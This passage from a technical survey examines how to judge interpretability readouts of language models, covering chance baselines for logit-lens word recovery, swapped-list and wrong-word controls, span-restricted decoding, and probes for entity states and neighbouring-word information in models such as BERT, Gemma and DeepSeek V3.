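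They also grouped the targets by length in characters and again took the best layer:

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In Qwen and Llama, longer tokens are harder to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to gather a long token from more positions. But short tokens are also the most common in English ("is", "of", "to"), and a common token is more likely to be in a top-5 list for reasons unrelated to the letters in the input. Both explanations predict lower scores for longer tokens, so the breakdown by length cannot distinguish them. It does show that short words alone do not produce the scores, since Llama still finds 72% of the longest tokens.

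Gemma's scores by token length are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. No length group scores above 91%, but the overall score is never below 95.7%. The breakdown leaves out single-character tokens, which could explain the difference only if they made up more than half of all targets. The breakdown probably uses a different sample of questions or a slightly different count.

The choice of K = 5 is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with K set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. In Gemma-2-9B, the only model for which they plot the results, larger values necessarily gave higher scores, but the curves over layers kept their shape, and recovery began and levelled off at about the same layers. This model had the highest scores and so depended least on long lists. The test does little to show whether the hits are genuine, because a 200-character question still supplies up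 to 200 items when K is 1, and a common word that ranks first at an unrelated position still counts as a hit.

### How many hits would chance produce?

The simplest chance level assumes that every top-K list is a random draw from the vocabulary V. A given target then has a probability of K/|V| of being in any one list. The probability that it appears in at least one of M independent lists is

1 − (1 − K/|V|)^M ≤ MK/|V|

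The bound on the right holds even if the lists resemble one another. It applies to every target, so it also limits the expected recovery score. With 200 characters, K = 5 and a vocabulary of 129,000 items, about the size of DeepSeek V3's, the bound is 1,000/129,000, or 0.8%. It would reach 1% at 258 characters, or 3.1% at 200 characters with K = 20. Choosing the best layer would add little, because each score in the table averages over a whole benchmark.

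Real top-K lists heavily favour some vocabulary items, often the ones a question is likely to contain. Comparing a recovery score of 51% with the 0.8% expected from random draws therefore makes the result look stronger than it is.

Common words are the clearest case. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five language models 50,000 text snippets from each of three collections and recorded the ten most likely next tokens for each snippet. If the lists were random, a token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would appear in about 10 of the 50,000 lists. For every model and collection, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000. The most frequent tokens were the line break, "the", "and", "in", the comma and the full stop.

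If a word is in a fifth of all lists and the lists are independent, it has a 98% chance of being in at least one of the lists above the 17 characters of "What is natural gas?". Set-based matching would count such a word as recovered in almost any question that contains it, whether or not the model had assembled it from its letters.

The favoured items also depend on the kind of text. For Pythia on a sample of the Pile, a mix of web pages, books and other documents, the number of lists containing a favoured item correlated at 0.71 with the item's frequency in that sample, but at only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of novels. A model given science questions would therefore tend to list words that are common in science questions, which include many of the targets.

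Nielsen and colleagues studied next-token predictions from the last layer, so their figures do not apply directly to embedding-matrix decoding of characters. When they compared the models' output vectors for different vocabulary items by distance, the items that came up most often were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, and how often an item came up did not depend on its frequency in text. Junk items in a top-5 list would displace real words and lower the recovery score. Common words seem the greater risk in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, because its input and output embedding matrices are tied. Gemma also has the highest recovery scores, so a baseline for common words would be especially useful there.

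Words related to the topic are a second source of accidental hits. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied a logit lens to the last token of names such as "Iron Man" in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. The highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". To measure this across many names, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in the remaining text. In the later layers, the share was close to 50%.

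Part of this relatedness is present before any layer has run. For the best of a name's input tokens, 19.3% of the top 50 in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J were related to the name. So when a model has rebuilt one word, its list will often include related words too. Multiple-choice questions put many related words in one input, since the wrong answers usually come from the same topic as the right one. If a question mentions both gas and oil, a model that has rebuilt only "gas" could get a second hit because "oil" is in the same list.

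One partial remedy is to remove the easy targets before scoring. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) did this for a different purpose, to test how well language models can complete sentences from a scientific field. They grouped sentences by keyword and excluded stop words such as "the", words of one or two characters, and words that occur in more than 80% of the groups. A stricter version lowers the limit to 50%. Excluding stop words and short words from "What is natural gas?" would leave only "natural" and "gas". A recovery score for these targets alone would be more informative, but it could still include hits on related words.

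### Swapping the lists between examples

Real top-K lists give a better chance level. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) obtained one by scoring each example against another example's list. They studied filler tokens, meaningless tokens such as a row of dots placed between a question and its answer. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer some questions better when filler gives them extra positions to compute in. For example, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

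In a typical question, a model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. This requires two intermediate values, 74 and 6, which appear in neither the question nor the dots. Brauer and colleagues looked for such values in the hidden states above the filler. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers, summed each token's scores over all these position-layer cells, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Like set-based matching, this method pools evidence over many positions and ignores where a hit occurred. It is stricter in one respect, because a token needs a strong score in some cells or a moderate score in many to rank near the top.

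They also corrected for favoured tokens by subtracting each token's average probability over all examples at the same layer and position before adding up the scores, so that a token with a high score everywhere drops out. In one test with ten dots, this raised the share of examples in which an AI judge named both intermediate values from 73.8% to 82.4%. It made results worse when the filler was a counting sequence ("1 2 3 4 5"), because it also suppressed digits that belonged to the right values. Another judge's success rate with ten guesses fell from 90.6% to 79.1%.

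The basic measure checks whether the intermediate value is among the top two numbers in the list or, for names, the top two words. If a question has two intermediate values, both must be there. In the assisted version, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads all 50 tokens, without the question or the model's answer, and guesses what the model was working on. These are the top-2 results in per cent, for questions that the model answered correctly:

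| Intermediate value | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Name of an element or city | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Name of an element or city | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Number calculated from equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

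For the control, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different example of the same task with the same filler and scored its guesses against the original answer. They ran this control on the three recall tasks with ten dots as filler. The top-2 rate fell to between 0% and 3.4% for every combination of task, model and judge. With Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, for instance, it fell from 92.9% to 1.1% for one recalled number and from 86.2% to 0.5% for the names of capital cities.

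A swapped list still contains the tokens the model tends to produce for that kind of question, including common words, formatting and typical numbers. The judge's prior over likely answers is also unchanged. Swapping removes only the match between the list and the particular question. The swapped score therefore includes the effect of these common tokens, which the calculation with random lists leaves out.

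One list in Brauer and colleagues' paper shows why the swapped score is useful. The list evidently comes from a question about boron and neptunium, which have atomic numbers 5 and 93. Its top ten tokens include the Chinese word for boron, "93", "5" and "Np", but also "uranium", neptunium's neighbour in the periodic table. If another question were about uranium, matching it against this list would produce an accidental hit, which would count towards the swapped score.

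A swapped score near zero is less impressive when the target is hard to guess. The task with two recalled numbers draws on about 100 elements, so a judge that named two at random would get both right only once in several thousand attempts. Sonnet's swapped score of 0% on that task was therefore almost certain in advance, and the tasks with one target are more informative. A looser rule can also raise the chance level considerably. For lists that missed at least one of the two numbers, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the top numbers included the sum or a number within one of either value. This was true of 98.4% of these lists, compared with 11% expected by chance.

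For the readout without a judge, they report a swap only for the equations. The calculated number was among the top five in 94.8% of real lists and 1.3% of swapped ones. The equations can also be used to check for simple copying. One of the numbers the model needed was printed in the question, but it reached the top five in only 21.9% of lists, far less often than the calculated number, so the lists do more than repeat the question. A swap without a judge would have been just as useful for the names of elements and cities, where the lenient matching rule accepts a fragment of four letters or two Chinese characters.

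### How much the judge adds

With Sonnet as the judge, the success rate for two recalled numbers in DeepSeek V3 rose from 35.2% to 82.3%. To find the source of the gain, Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers from the lists. Sonnet's rate then fell to 36.4% on DeepSeek V3, about the same as with no judge, and from 90.0% to 73.1% on Kimi K2. The gain therefore depends on other tokens in the list, mainly the names of elements and pieces of those names.

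They then restored the names and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet's rate was 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses numbers from the list rather than generating them. The sharp drop supports this explanation for most of the gain. But Sonnet still named both correct numbers in more than a third of the DeepSeek V3 examples when neither was in the list, presumably by converting "boron" to 5 and "Np" to 93. The names carry real information from the hidden states, since swapping the lists destroys the result. However, the assisted rate partly measures what someone who knows chemistry can work out from a list, so it can't be compared with an exact-match rate.

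### What a swap would show for word recovery

Yang and colleagues report no swapped score. A researcher could compute one by counting how many of one question's targets appear in the pooled set P from another question. The two questions should come from the same benchmark and have about the same number of characters, because a longer question supplies more lists. The difference between the real and swapped scores would be analogous to selectivity, with the swapped score in place of control-task accuracy.

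The swapped score would almost certainly be higher than in the filler study, because many targets in word recovery occur in many different questions. Suppose 10 of a question's 25 distinct tokens are punctuation marks and words such as "the", "of" and "which" that appear in the pooled lists of nearly every question. The swapped score would then be at least 40%. Gemma's 96% would still be far above it, but Qwen's 51% would leave only about 11 points of recovery specific to the question. The token counts are invented, but they show why we can't tell from a chance level of 0.8% how much of a score near 50% reflects rebuilt words.

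Swapping in lists from another question also fails to correct for one kind of accidental hit. The list from the right question may contain the right word at the wrong position, because the model carried it there from elsewhere or because it fits the question's topic. These hits disappear after the swap, so the comparison counts them as genuine. They can support the claim that the model represents the word somewhere, but not that it assembled the word at the positions of its letters.

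### The wrong-word baseline

Another way to measure accidental hits is to search the same text for a word that should not be there. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used such a baseline for a readout that produces whole sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, a trained verbalizer turns a hidden state into a short description, and a second trained part tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the verbalizer to include what the hidden state contains.

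The usual objection to such readouts is that the verbalizer might infer the nearby text from the hidden state and write about that text. To test this, Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", one for each copy. They applied verbalizers trained on the original models to these copies, without further training, and counted the positions where the description contained the secret word.

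The prompts did not contain any of the three words, and the three copies of each model received exactly the same text. At these shared positions, the results were:

| Original model | Copy's own word (% of positions) | Either of the other two words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5 | 0.3 |

A verbalizer that only described the text would name the three words equally often in all three copies. The right-hand column is a slightly harsh baseline because it counts two wrong words against one right one. The hidden states therefore carry information about the secret word that is not in the prompt. Since each copy conceals its word throughout a conversation, this result does not link the information to any particular position.

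These figures are shares of positions. They would look very different under set-based matching, which counts a hit if the description at any position names the word. In the full conversations with the copies of Qwen2.5-7B, including the models' replies, descriptions named the right word at 19.8% of positions and a wrong one at 1.9%, a tenfold difference. The conversations averaged 76 positions. If hits at different positions were independent, a wrong word would appear at least once in about 77% of conversations (1 − (1 − 0.019)^76), and the right word in practically all of them. Accidental hits probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower the 77%, but set-based matching would still hide much of the difference. Gemma-3-27B's results would hardly change, because only one of its 5,531 descriptions named a wrong word.

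The same baseline would work for word recovery. A researcher could pair each target with a token that is absent from the question but similar in length, frequency and topic, such as "oil" for "gas", and count how often each of the two appears in the pooled lists. Finding "gas" would then be evidence of word recovery only to the extent that it appears more often than "oil".

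## Span-restricted decoding: counting a hit only where it belongs

A swapped list or a wrong-word baseline estimates how many hits are accidental, but neither accounts for where in the question a hit occurs. Set-based matching counts "natural" as recovered even if it appears only in the list above the last letter of "gas", whereas span-restricted decoding counts it only if it appears above one of the letters of "natural" itself. Yang and colleagues also scored their hidden states this way to check their main results, and called the method in-group decoding.

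### The in-group score

Each canonical token covers a run of consecutive characters, its span. If a token t starts at position s and the next token starts at position e, the span of t runs from s to e − 1. The in-group score at a given layer takes three steps:

1. Keep the K highest-scoring vocabulary items at each character position, as in set-based matching.
2. For each token t, pool only the lists above its own characters: P_group(t) = TopK(p_s) ∪ … ∪ TopK(p_(e−1))
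3. Count the tokens that appear in their own pools, and divide by the number of targets:

R_group = (number of t in T for which t ∈ P_group(t)) / |T|

With K = 5, "gas" now has 15 places to appear in "What is natural gas?" instead of 85.

The in-group score can never exceed the set-based score R. A token's characters are all part of the question, so P_group(t) is a subset of P, the pool from the whole question. Any token in P_group(t) is therefore also in P, and both scores divide by the same number of targets. Hence

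R_group ≤ R

The difference R − R_group is the share of targets whose only hits lie outside their own spans, not the share of all hits that lie outside. A token that appears once in its own span and at twenty unrelated positions counts as found under both rules, so it adds nothing to the difference.

### An invented example

Suppose a model receives "the cat sat down" one letter at a time, and K = 2. Without the spaces, the phrase has 13 letters, and so 13 lists. The table shows four of these invented lists, and the other nine contain none of the four words.

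| Position | Top-2 list |
|---|---|
| "e" of "the" | the, then |
| "t" of "cat" | cat, sat |
| "t" of "sat" | at, seat |
| "n" of "down" | own, town |

Set-based matching finds "the", "cat" and "sat" but not "down", so the score is 3/4. Under the span restriction, "sat" no longer counts because the only list that contains it is above a letter of "cat", so the score falls to 2/4.

The hidden state above the "t" of "cat" contains nothing from later positions, so the hit on "sat" cannot be a word the model assembled from its letters. The model may have predicted the next word, or the vectors for "sat" and "cat" may be similar.

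### What Yang and colleagues found

Across all models and benchmarks, the in-group scores were slightly lower than the set-based ones. Yang and colleagues plot the gap as pairs of curves over the layers but do not give it in numbers. The order of the models and benchmarks stayed the same, as did the shapes of the curves. For example, Gemma-2-9B still levelled off early, and Llama-3.2-3B still rose in two stages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the recovered words are localised to the spans they came from, and that stray matches elsewhere do not explain their main results.

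Because of the inequality, the score could not rise, so only the size of the drop is informative. A small drop rules out one explanation of the set-based scores, that many targets were recovered through a single stray hit equally likely to fall anywhere in the question. In a 200-character question, such a hit would land in the right span for a five-letter target only 2.5% of the time, so the restriction would have removed nearly all of these targets and the score would have fallen steeply.

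The small drop is weaker evidence against accidental hits on words that appear in many lists. If a word is in a fifth of all lists and the lists are independent, it has a 67% chance of appearing above at least one letter of a five-letter span, and a 49% chance for a three-letter span. Many accidental hits on common words would therefore survive the restriction and keep the drop small.

The in-group score also doesn't fully support the claim that the words are localised. A high score means that words can be decoded from their own letters, but they might be decoded just as well from other positions, which the score ignores.

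### What the restriction removes

Yang and colleagues do not sort the hits outside a token's span by cause, so the causes below are inferences from how transformers work.

Some of the excluded hits are the model's guesses about words it has not yet read. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives examples from a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. In one, a user says "explain their pros and cons". Logit-lens readings from the middle layers include "and" when the user has reached "pros", and "cons" when the user has reached "and". Set-based matching would count both words as found before the model had heard them. These examples are illustrative and do not show how common such guesses are. Yang and colleagues' readout probably picks up fewer of them than the logit lens, except in tied models such as Gemma-2-9B.

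Span-restricted decoding also excludes hits that are copies of a word that attention has carried to later positions. Whether to exclude them depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model rebuilds words somewhere, the set-based score is more suitable, provided it comes with a baseline for accidental hits.

The restriction also makes chance hits less likely. In a 200-character question with K = 5, a five-letter word has 25 places to appear instead of 1,000, which lowers the limit for random lists from 0.8% to about 0.02%. Hits on related words, such as "oil" in a list above "gas", also become rarer.

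### Words assembled after their last letter

A span restriction can also discard genuine recoveries. At the last letter of "gas", the input does not yet show whether the word is complete, because it could continue as "gasoline". The model might represent "gas" only at the following character, which lies outside the span, and the in-group score would then count the word as missing. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

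Research on words split into larger pieces suggests that this may be uncommon. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied words of two to six pieces and found that models compose them at the last piece. But when they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama 2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word like "draft" or "diet". When they split it into "ad" and "vanced", the predictions closely matched those for the whole word. Splitting a word into single letters creates many more chances for such misreadings, and the model might correct some of them only after the word has ended.

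A researcher could test for late assembly by extending every span one character to the right. Extending a span can't lower the score, so the result needs a comparison, such as extending every span one character to the left, which adds the same number of lists. If the rightward extension yields many more hits than the leftward one, the original spans were probably too narrow, although some of the extra hits could be copies of words the model had already assembled.

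The restriction can also lower the score at later layers, even for words that the model assembled correctly. By then, the hidden state at a word's last letter may have changed to represent the next token, while a copy of the word remains at a later position. The word is then a miss under the in-group score but a hit under the set-based score. The gap between the two curves could therefore widen with depth either because correctly assembled words are found only at later positions or because the set-based score includes more guesses about upcoming words.

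### Accidental hits inside the span

A hit inside the span may still be a guess from context. After "What is natural", a model might list "gas" as soon as it reads the "g". The in-group score counts this as a recovery, although the model has not yet read the other two letters.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule that avoids most of this problem. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split each one at random into two to five pieces, and kept the 100 preceding tokens of the original text as context. They also decoded with the input embedding matrix, but they counted a word as found only if it ranked first at its last piece, so each word could be counted at only one position. At layer 15 of Llama 2-7B, the best layer, more than 80% of words still met this rule.

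By the last piece, the model has read the whole word, so a correct top-ranked item is less likely to be a guess. Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the test without the preceding text, and scores were only slightly lower, which suggests that context contributed little. This supports the idea that models can rebuild a word within its span, but the input in these tests was much closer to normal text than a string of single characters is.

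Kaplan and colleagues' results also show that pooling over layers can raise a score, as pooling over positions does. They found 93.2% of the split words in at least one layer, compared with just over 80% in the best single layer. The difference was larger for words with typos, where the model had to recover the correct spelling. They found 66% of those words in at least one layer and about 40% in the best single layer.

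### Words that occur more than once

The in-group formula does not specify how to score a repeated word. T contains each distinct token once, but a word that occurs five times has five spans. A researcher could require a hit in at least one span, require a hit in every span, or score each occurrence separately.

The choice can matter more than the restriction itself. A three-letter word such as "the" might occur five times and be in a fifth of all lists. If the lists are again assumed to be independent, the chance of a hit is 96% in at least one of its spans but only 3% in all five. If each occurrence counts separately, the expected score is 49%. All of these hits could occur without the model having assembled the word.

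The in-group score is guaranteed not to exceed the set-based score only if both use the same targets. Scoring each occurrence of a word separately can break this guarantee. Suppose a model is given "the cat and the dog" and recovers only "the", both times in the right place. Set-based matching counts one of four distinct words, or 25%, while counting occurrences gives two of five, or 40%.

### Comparing with a shifted span

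The most useful addition would be a comparison with a wrong span of the same length, which Yang and colleagues do not report. For each target, a researcher would check whether the token appears in the lists above an equally long stretch of the same question where the token does not occur. If R_shift is the share of targets found this way, then

R_group − R_shift

measures how much more often words appear above their own letters than elsewhere. Both scores use the same number of lists for each target, so a common word benefits equally from both. The lists also come from the same question, so hits due to its general topic affect both scores as well, which is not the case with lists swapped between questions.

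In the invented example, suppose each span moves left by its own length, except the span for "the", which must move right. The span for "sat" then covers the letters of "cat", where the list entry for "sat" is, and none of the other words appears in its shifted span. R_shift is therefore 1/4, compared with an R_group of 2/4. The shifted spans achieve half of the in-group score, although four words are far too few to estimate this reliably.

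The direction of the shift affects what the comparison measures. A span to the left of the word can contain guesses and chance hits, but nothing that the model took from the word's own letters, while a span to the right can also contain copies. Reporting the two separately would be sensible. Where possible, the wrong span should also cover a whole word of the same length. A list above the end of a word may contain more whole words than a list above its middle, so a span that cuts across two words could make R_shift misleadingly low.

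### Locating the state of an entity

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had already made this kind of comparison for information about objects in a text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, they asked whether BART and T5 represent the situation that a text describes, and at which tokens. Both models have an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the output. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so an early token's hidden state can contain information from later sentences.

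One of their datasets, Alchemy, starts with the contents of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". Instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids follow. The probe had to work out the final contents of each beaker from the encoder's hidden states. It consists of three parts:

- A proposition embedder turns a statement, such as "the second beaker has 1 red", into a vector by running it through the same encoder and averaging the hidden states.
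- A localiser selects certain tokens of the original text and averages their hidden states.
- A linear classifier uses the two vectors to decide whether the statement is true.

For a statement φ and a text x with hidden states E(x), the prediction is

cls(embed(φ), loc(φ, E(x)))

Changing only the localiser, loc, and retraining the classifier tests where the information can be decoded.

When the localiser averaged all eight tokens of a beaker's opening description, the probe got the final contents right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. Assuming that nothing had changed gave 62.7%, and always choosing the most common final contents gave 32.4%. Li, Nye and Andreas then trained separate probes on single tokens, each taken either from the beaker's own description or from the same place in another beaker's. The colour word of the right beaker worked best, while tokens from the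 wrong beakers scored barely above 32.4%. Each localiser used exactly one token from the same kind of phrase, so the comparison shifts the span without changing its length.

The comparison shows that the right beaker's tokens carry information about its contents, but some of that information may come directly from the input text. If no instruction affects a beaker, its final colour is the colour word in its opening description, so the probe could succeed using only a trace of that word. BART's probe was wrong for 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. All its wrong answers were either the original contents or "empty". *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) notes that later research attributed most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases. The evidence that these tokens hold updated contents is therefore weaker than the overall accuracy suggests.

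The second dataset, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of simple text adventures in which a player moves around and handles objects. Here the localiser averaged all mentions of an object, and the comparison used the mentions of a randomly chosen other object. For example, the probe might have to tell whether a chest was open from the mentions of an old key. These are the percentages of objects, and of whole situations, for which every fact was right:

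| Tokens read | Objects, BART | Objects, T5 | Situations, BART | Situations, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own mentions | 91.3 | 94.6 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| Another object's mentions | 88.9 | 93.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 |

Decoding from the right mentions scores only 2.4 points higher than the second row, so 91.3% is weaker evidence than it would look alone that BART stores an object's state at its mentions. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore describe the states as roughly localised, to a degree that depends on the data and the model.

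The probe's design may partly explain the small difference. The classifier also receives the statement, which names the object in question, so a mention of the key that summarised the whole scene could be enough to answer a question about the chest. The facts may also be related to one another, since all the games have the same room layout. If the probe had been tested only on the right mentions, the result would have looked like localisation and neither explanation would have seemed necessary.

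In TextWorld, the choice among several mentions of an object can also change accuracy by several points, and averaging over all of these correct spans can be worse than choosing one. On the full test set, the probe got 55.1% of situations entirely right with BART when it read only the last mention of each object, compared with 49.6% for the first mention and 48.7% for the average of all mentions. T5 also did best with the last mention, at 58.6%.

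Some facts, such as "the old key is in the chest," concern two objects and so belong to no single span. With T5, a probe that read the mentions of one object at a time got all such relations right in 55.5% of situations, about the same as the 54.4% for a probe that combined both objects. With BART, combining them raised the score from 41.4% to 49.6%. A rule that assigned the fact only to the key would exclude the chest, from which it can also be decoded.

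### When the right mention is the wrong place to look

In generative models, the information may be easiest to decode from a token outside every mention. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and finally an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes to predict which of 100 possible objects were in a box.

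If the model kept a running record at each mention, a probe should be able to read a box's current contents from its number in the latest operation. Tang and colleagues compared this position with two positions in the final sentence. The results for CodeLlama-13B, in per cent, were:

| Token read | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Box number in the final sentence | 77 | 36 | 9 |
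| "the" at the end | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe found, and precision is the share of objects it placed in the box that were there. Accuracy covers all objects mentioned in the text, most of which are not in the box, so a probe can score well by usually predicting "not present". Probing at the box number in an operation gives almost the same accuracy as probing at the final "the", but about seven out of eight objects that the probe placed in the box from the box number did not belong there.

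The low scores at the box numbers in the operations may reflect the choice of layer. Tang and colleagues probed these tokens only at the last layer, because probes on the final "the" had worked best near the end of the network, but the best layer may differ between tokens. When they decoded whether the current operation had added or removed an object, the signal at the object and box-number tokens was strongest around layers 5 to 10. However, the signals for removed objects did not accumulate from one operation to the next, which supports their view that the model keeps no running record.

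They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only once the final sentence makes clear which box it needs. The contents were easiest to decode from the final "the", which is not a mention of any box, so a score restricted to box mentions would leave that position out.

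## How attention moves information between positions

Attention copies information between positions, so the hidden state at a word's position doesn't represent only that word. For example, the hidden state at "the" can reveal a box's contents even though "the" doesn't mention the box. A probe that reads a hidden state may therefore rely on any word the model has connected to that position.

Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a position i, a head compares the hidden state h_i with the hidden state h_j at every position j it has access to, and turns the results into weights α_ij that add up to 1. Leaving out normalisation, it then adds this vector to position i:

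update_i = Σ_j α_ij W h_j

The model learns the matrix W during training. If a head at "gas" gives "natural" a weight of 0.9, most of what it adds at "gas" comes from "natural". The next layer works on the updated hidden states, so information can also travel in stages, for example from "natural" to "gas" in one layer and from "gas" to the question mark in the next. In a generative model, j is never later than i, while in BERT j covers the whole text because attention runs in both directions.

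### Recovering the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how precisely a hidden state records the words around it. They trained small MLP probes on English web text to name a nearby word from the hidden state of a single token. There was a separate probe for the word itself and for each of the three words on either side, with 8,282 possible answers. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

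| Hidden states | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer for each | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, word vectors | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

ELMo's word vectors contain no context, so the last row shows how often a probe can predict a neighbour from the word alone, such as "States" after "United". BERT's input layer gave similar figures, between 6% and 12%. Accuracy for the word itself reached only about 85%, probably because some test words never occurred in the training data, so 62.3% for the next word is closer to the maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests.

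The next word was easiest to recover from BERT's layer 3, which fits an earlier finding that one attention head in that layer concentrates on the next token. These accuracies may understate how much a probe can learn about neighbouring words. If a hidden state does not reveal whether the next word is "walk" or "walks", the probe guesses wrong about half the time, even though either answer would do for many tasks.

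### The context-only hypothesis

If the hidden state of "run" also reveals the previous word, a probe that reads only that state can learn that "run" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they", even if the model does not represent parts of speech. The neighbour-identity results therefore undermine the common assumption that a probe reading one hidden state at a time cannot work out relations between words, and so can predict a grammatical property only if the model already represents it.

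Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis: the only information the probe uses is the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that any study claiming to have found linguistic structure in hidden states should be able to reject it, and that the usual controls cannot do so:

- **Control tasks** measure memorisation, not how much the probe relies on neighbours when it predicts the real labels.
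- **Word vectors without context** contain no neighbours, so hidden states should beat them even if the hypothesis is true.
- **Untrained networks** do mix neighbouring words into each hidden state. But a trained network might do better only because it preserves those words more clearly.

Restricting the probe does not resolve the question either. If a middle layer of BERT held grammatical relations in a ready-made form, its advantage over the input layer should be greatest for the weakest probes. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this by training probes on 64 to 4,096 examples to name the grammatical relation between two words. With up to 1,024 examples, probes did better on the input layer than on layer 6. They suggest that probes first learn simple cues, such as the word "the", which are easier to recognise in the input layer.

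The length of the vectors also affects such comparisons. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of each ELMo word vector by appending a copy of it, which adds no information, the word vectors overtook ELMo's first layer for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples. With all the training data, the first layer scored 85.7% and the word vectors 72.9%. Limiting the training data is therefore a risky way to compare layers, even though it can raise selectivity.

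The context-only hypothesis is most plausible for properties that depend on adjacent words. The probes correctly identified words three positions away only 14.7% of the time, so a probe for relations between distant words would have little exact information to use, although approximate information might be enough.

A researcher can estimate how much the surrounding words can explain by giving a probe those words without the model's processing. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used a baseline of this kind in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, where they probed BERT for semantic classes, such as whether "Apple" refers to an organisation or a food. The baseline averaged the context-free vectors of all the word pieces in the sentence. BERT's lowest layer did slightly worse than the baseline, but higher layers beat it by up to 0.16 in F1,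 a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

So the presence of certain words in the sentence does not fully explain BERT's results. But the baseline ignores word order, and under the context-only hypothesis a probe could use information about which word comes just before or after the target. A stricter baseline would give the probe a separate vector for each neighbour.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many surrounding words BERT received, and most of the gain came from the nearest few. In "The Azande speak Zande", the probe failed to classify "Zande" as a language when BERT received that word alone, but succeeded when the input included two words on each side. The word "speak" may have provided nearly all the context required for the correct classification.

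### Which words carry information about which others

Neighbour-identity probes show how much information travels a given distance, but not whether some kinds of word receive more of it than others. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) studied this in *Spying on your neighbors*, using sentences of a single form, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained an MLP probe on one position at a time to predict a property of another word. For example, a probe might use the hidden state of "questioned" to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. The other noun properties were gender and animacy (whether the noun refers to a living being).

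The test sentences were designed so that no word other than the one being tested would give the answer away. Those testing for the subject's number, for instance, used only past-tense verbs, because a present-tense verb such as "questions" would reveal a singular subject. As a check, the probes were also run on GloVe vectors, which contain no context. They scored at chance for every word except the one whose property was in question. If a probe succeeds at another position in the model, then, the model must have moved the information there.

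Klafka and Ettinger compared the final layers of BERT, ELMo and the original 2018 GPT. In GPT, probes could decode the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from nearly every token, starting at the subject. The exception was animacy at the subject noun, where the probe did worse than at the verb or the object. From the object noun's hidden state, probes could even decode more about the subject than about the object.

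Information spread more selectively in BERT. Probes could decode the subject's number and animacy well from all positions. They could decode its gender almost perfectly from the subject noun, but only about 75% of the time from other positions, compared with 50% for guessing. High accuracy at a word's own position can therefore be good evidence that one property is localised there but poor evidence for another, even in the same model and sentence.

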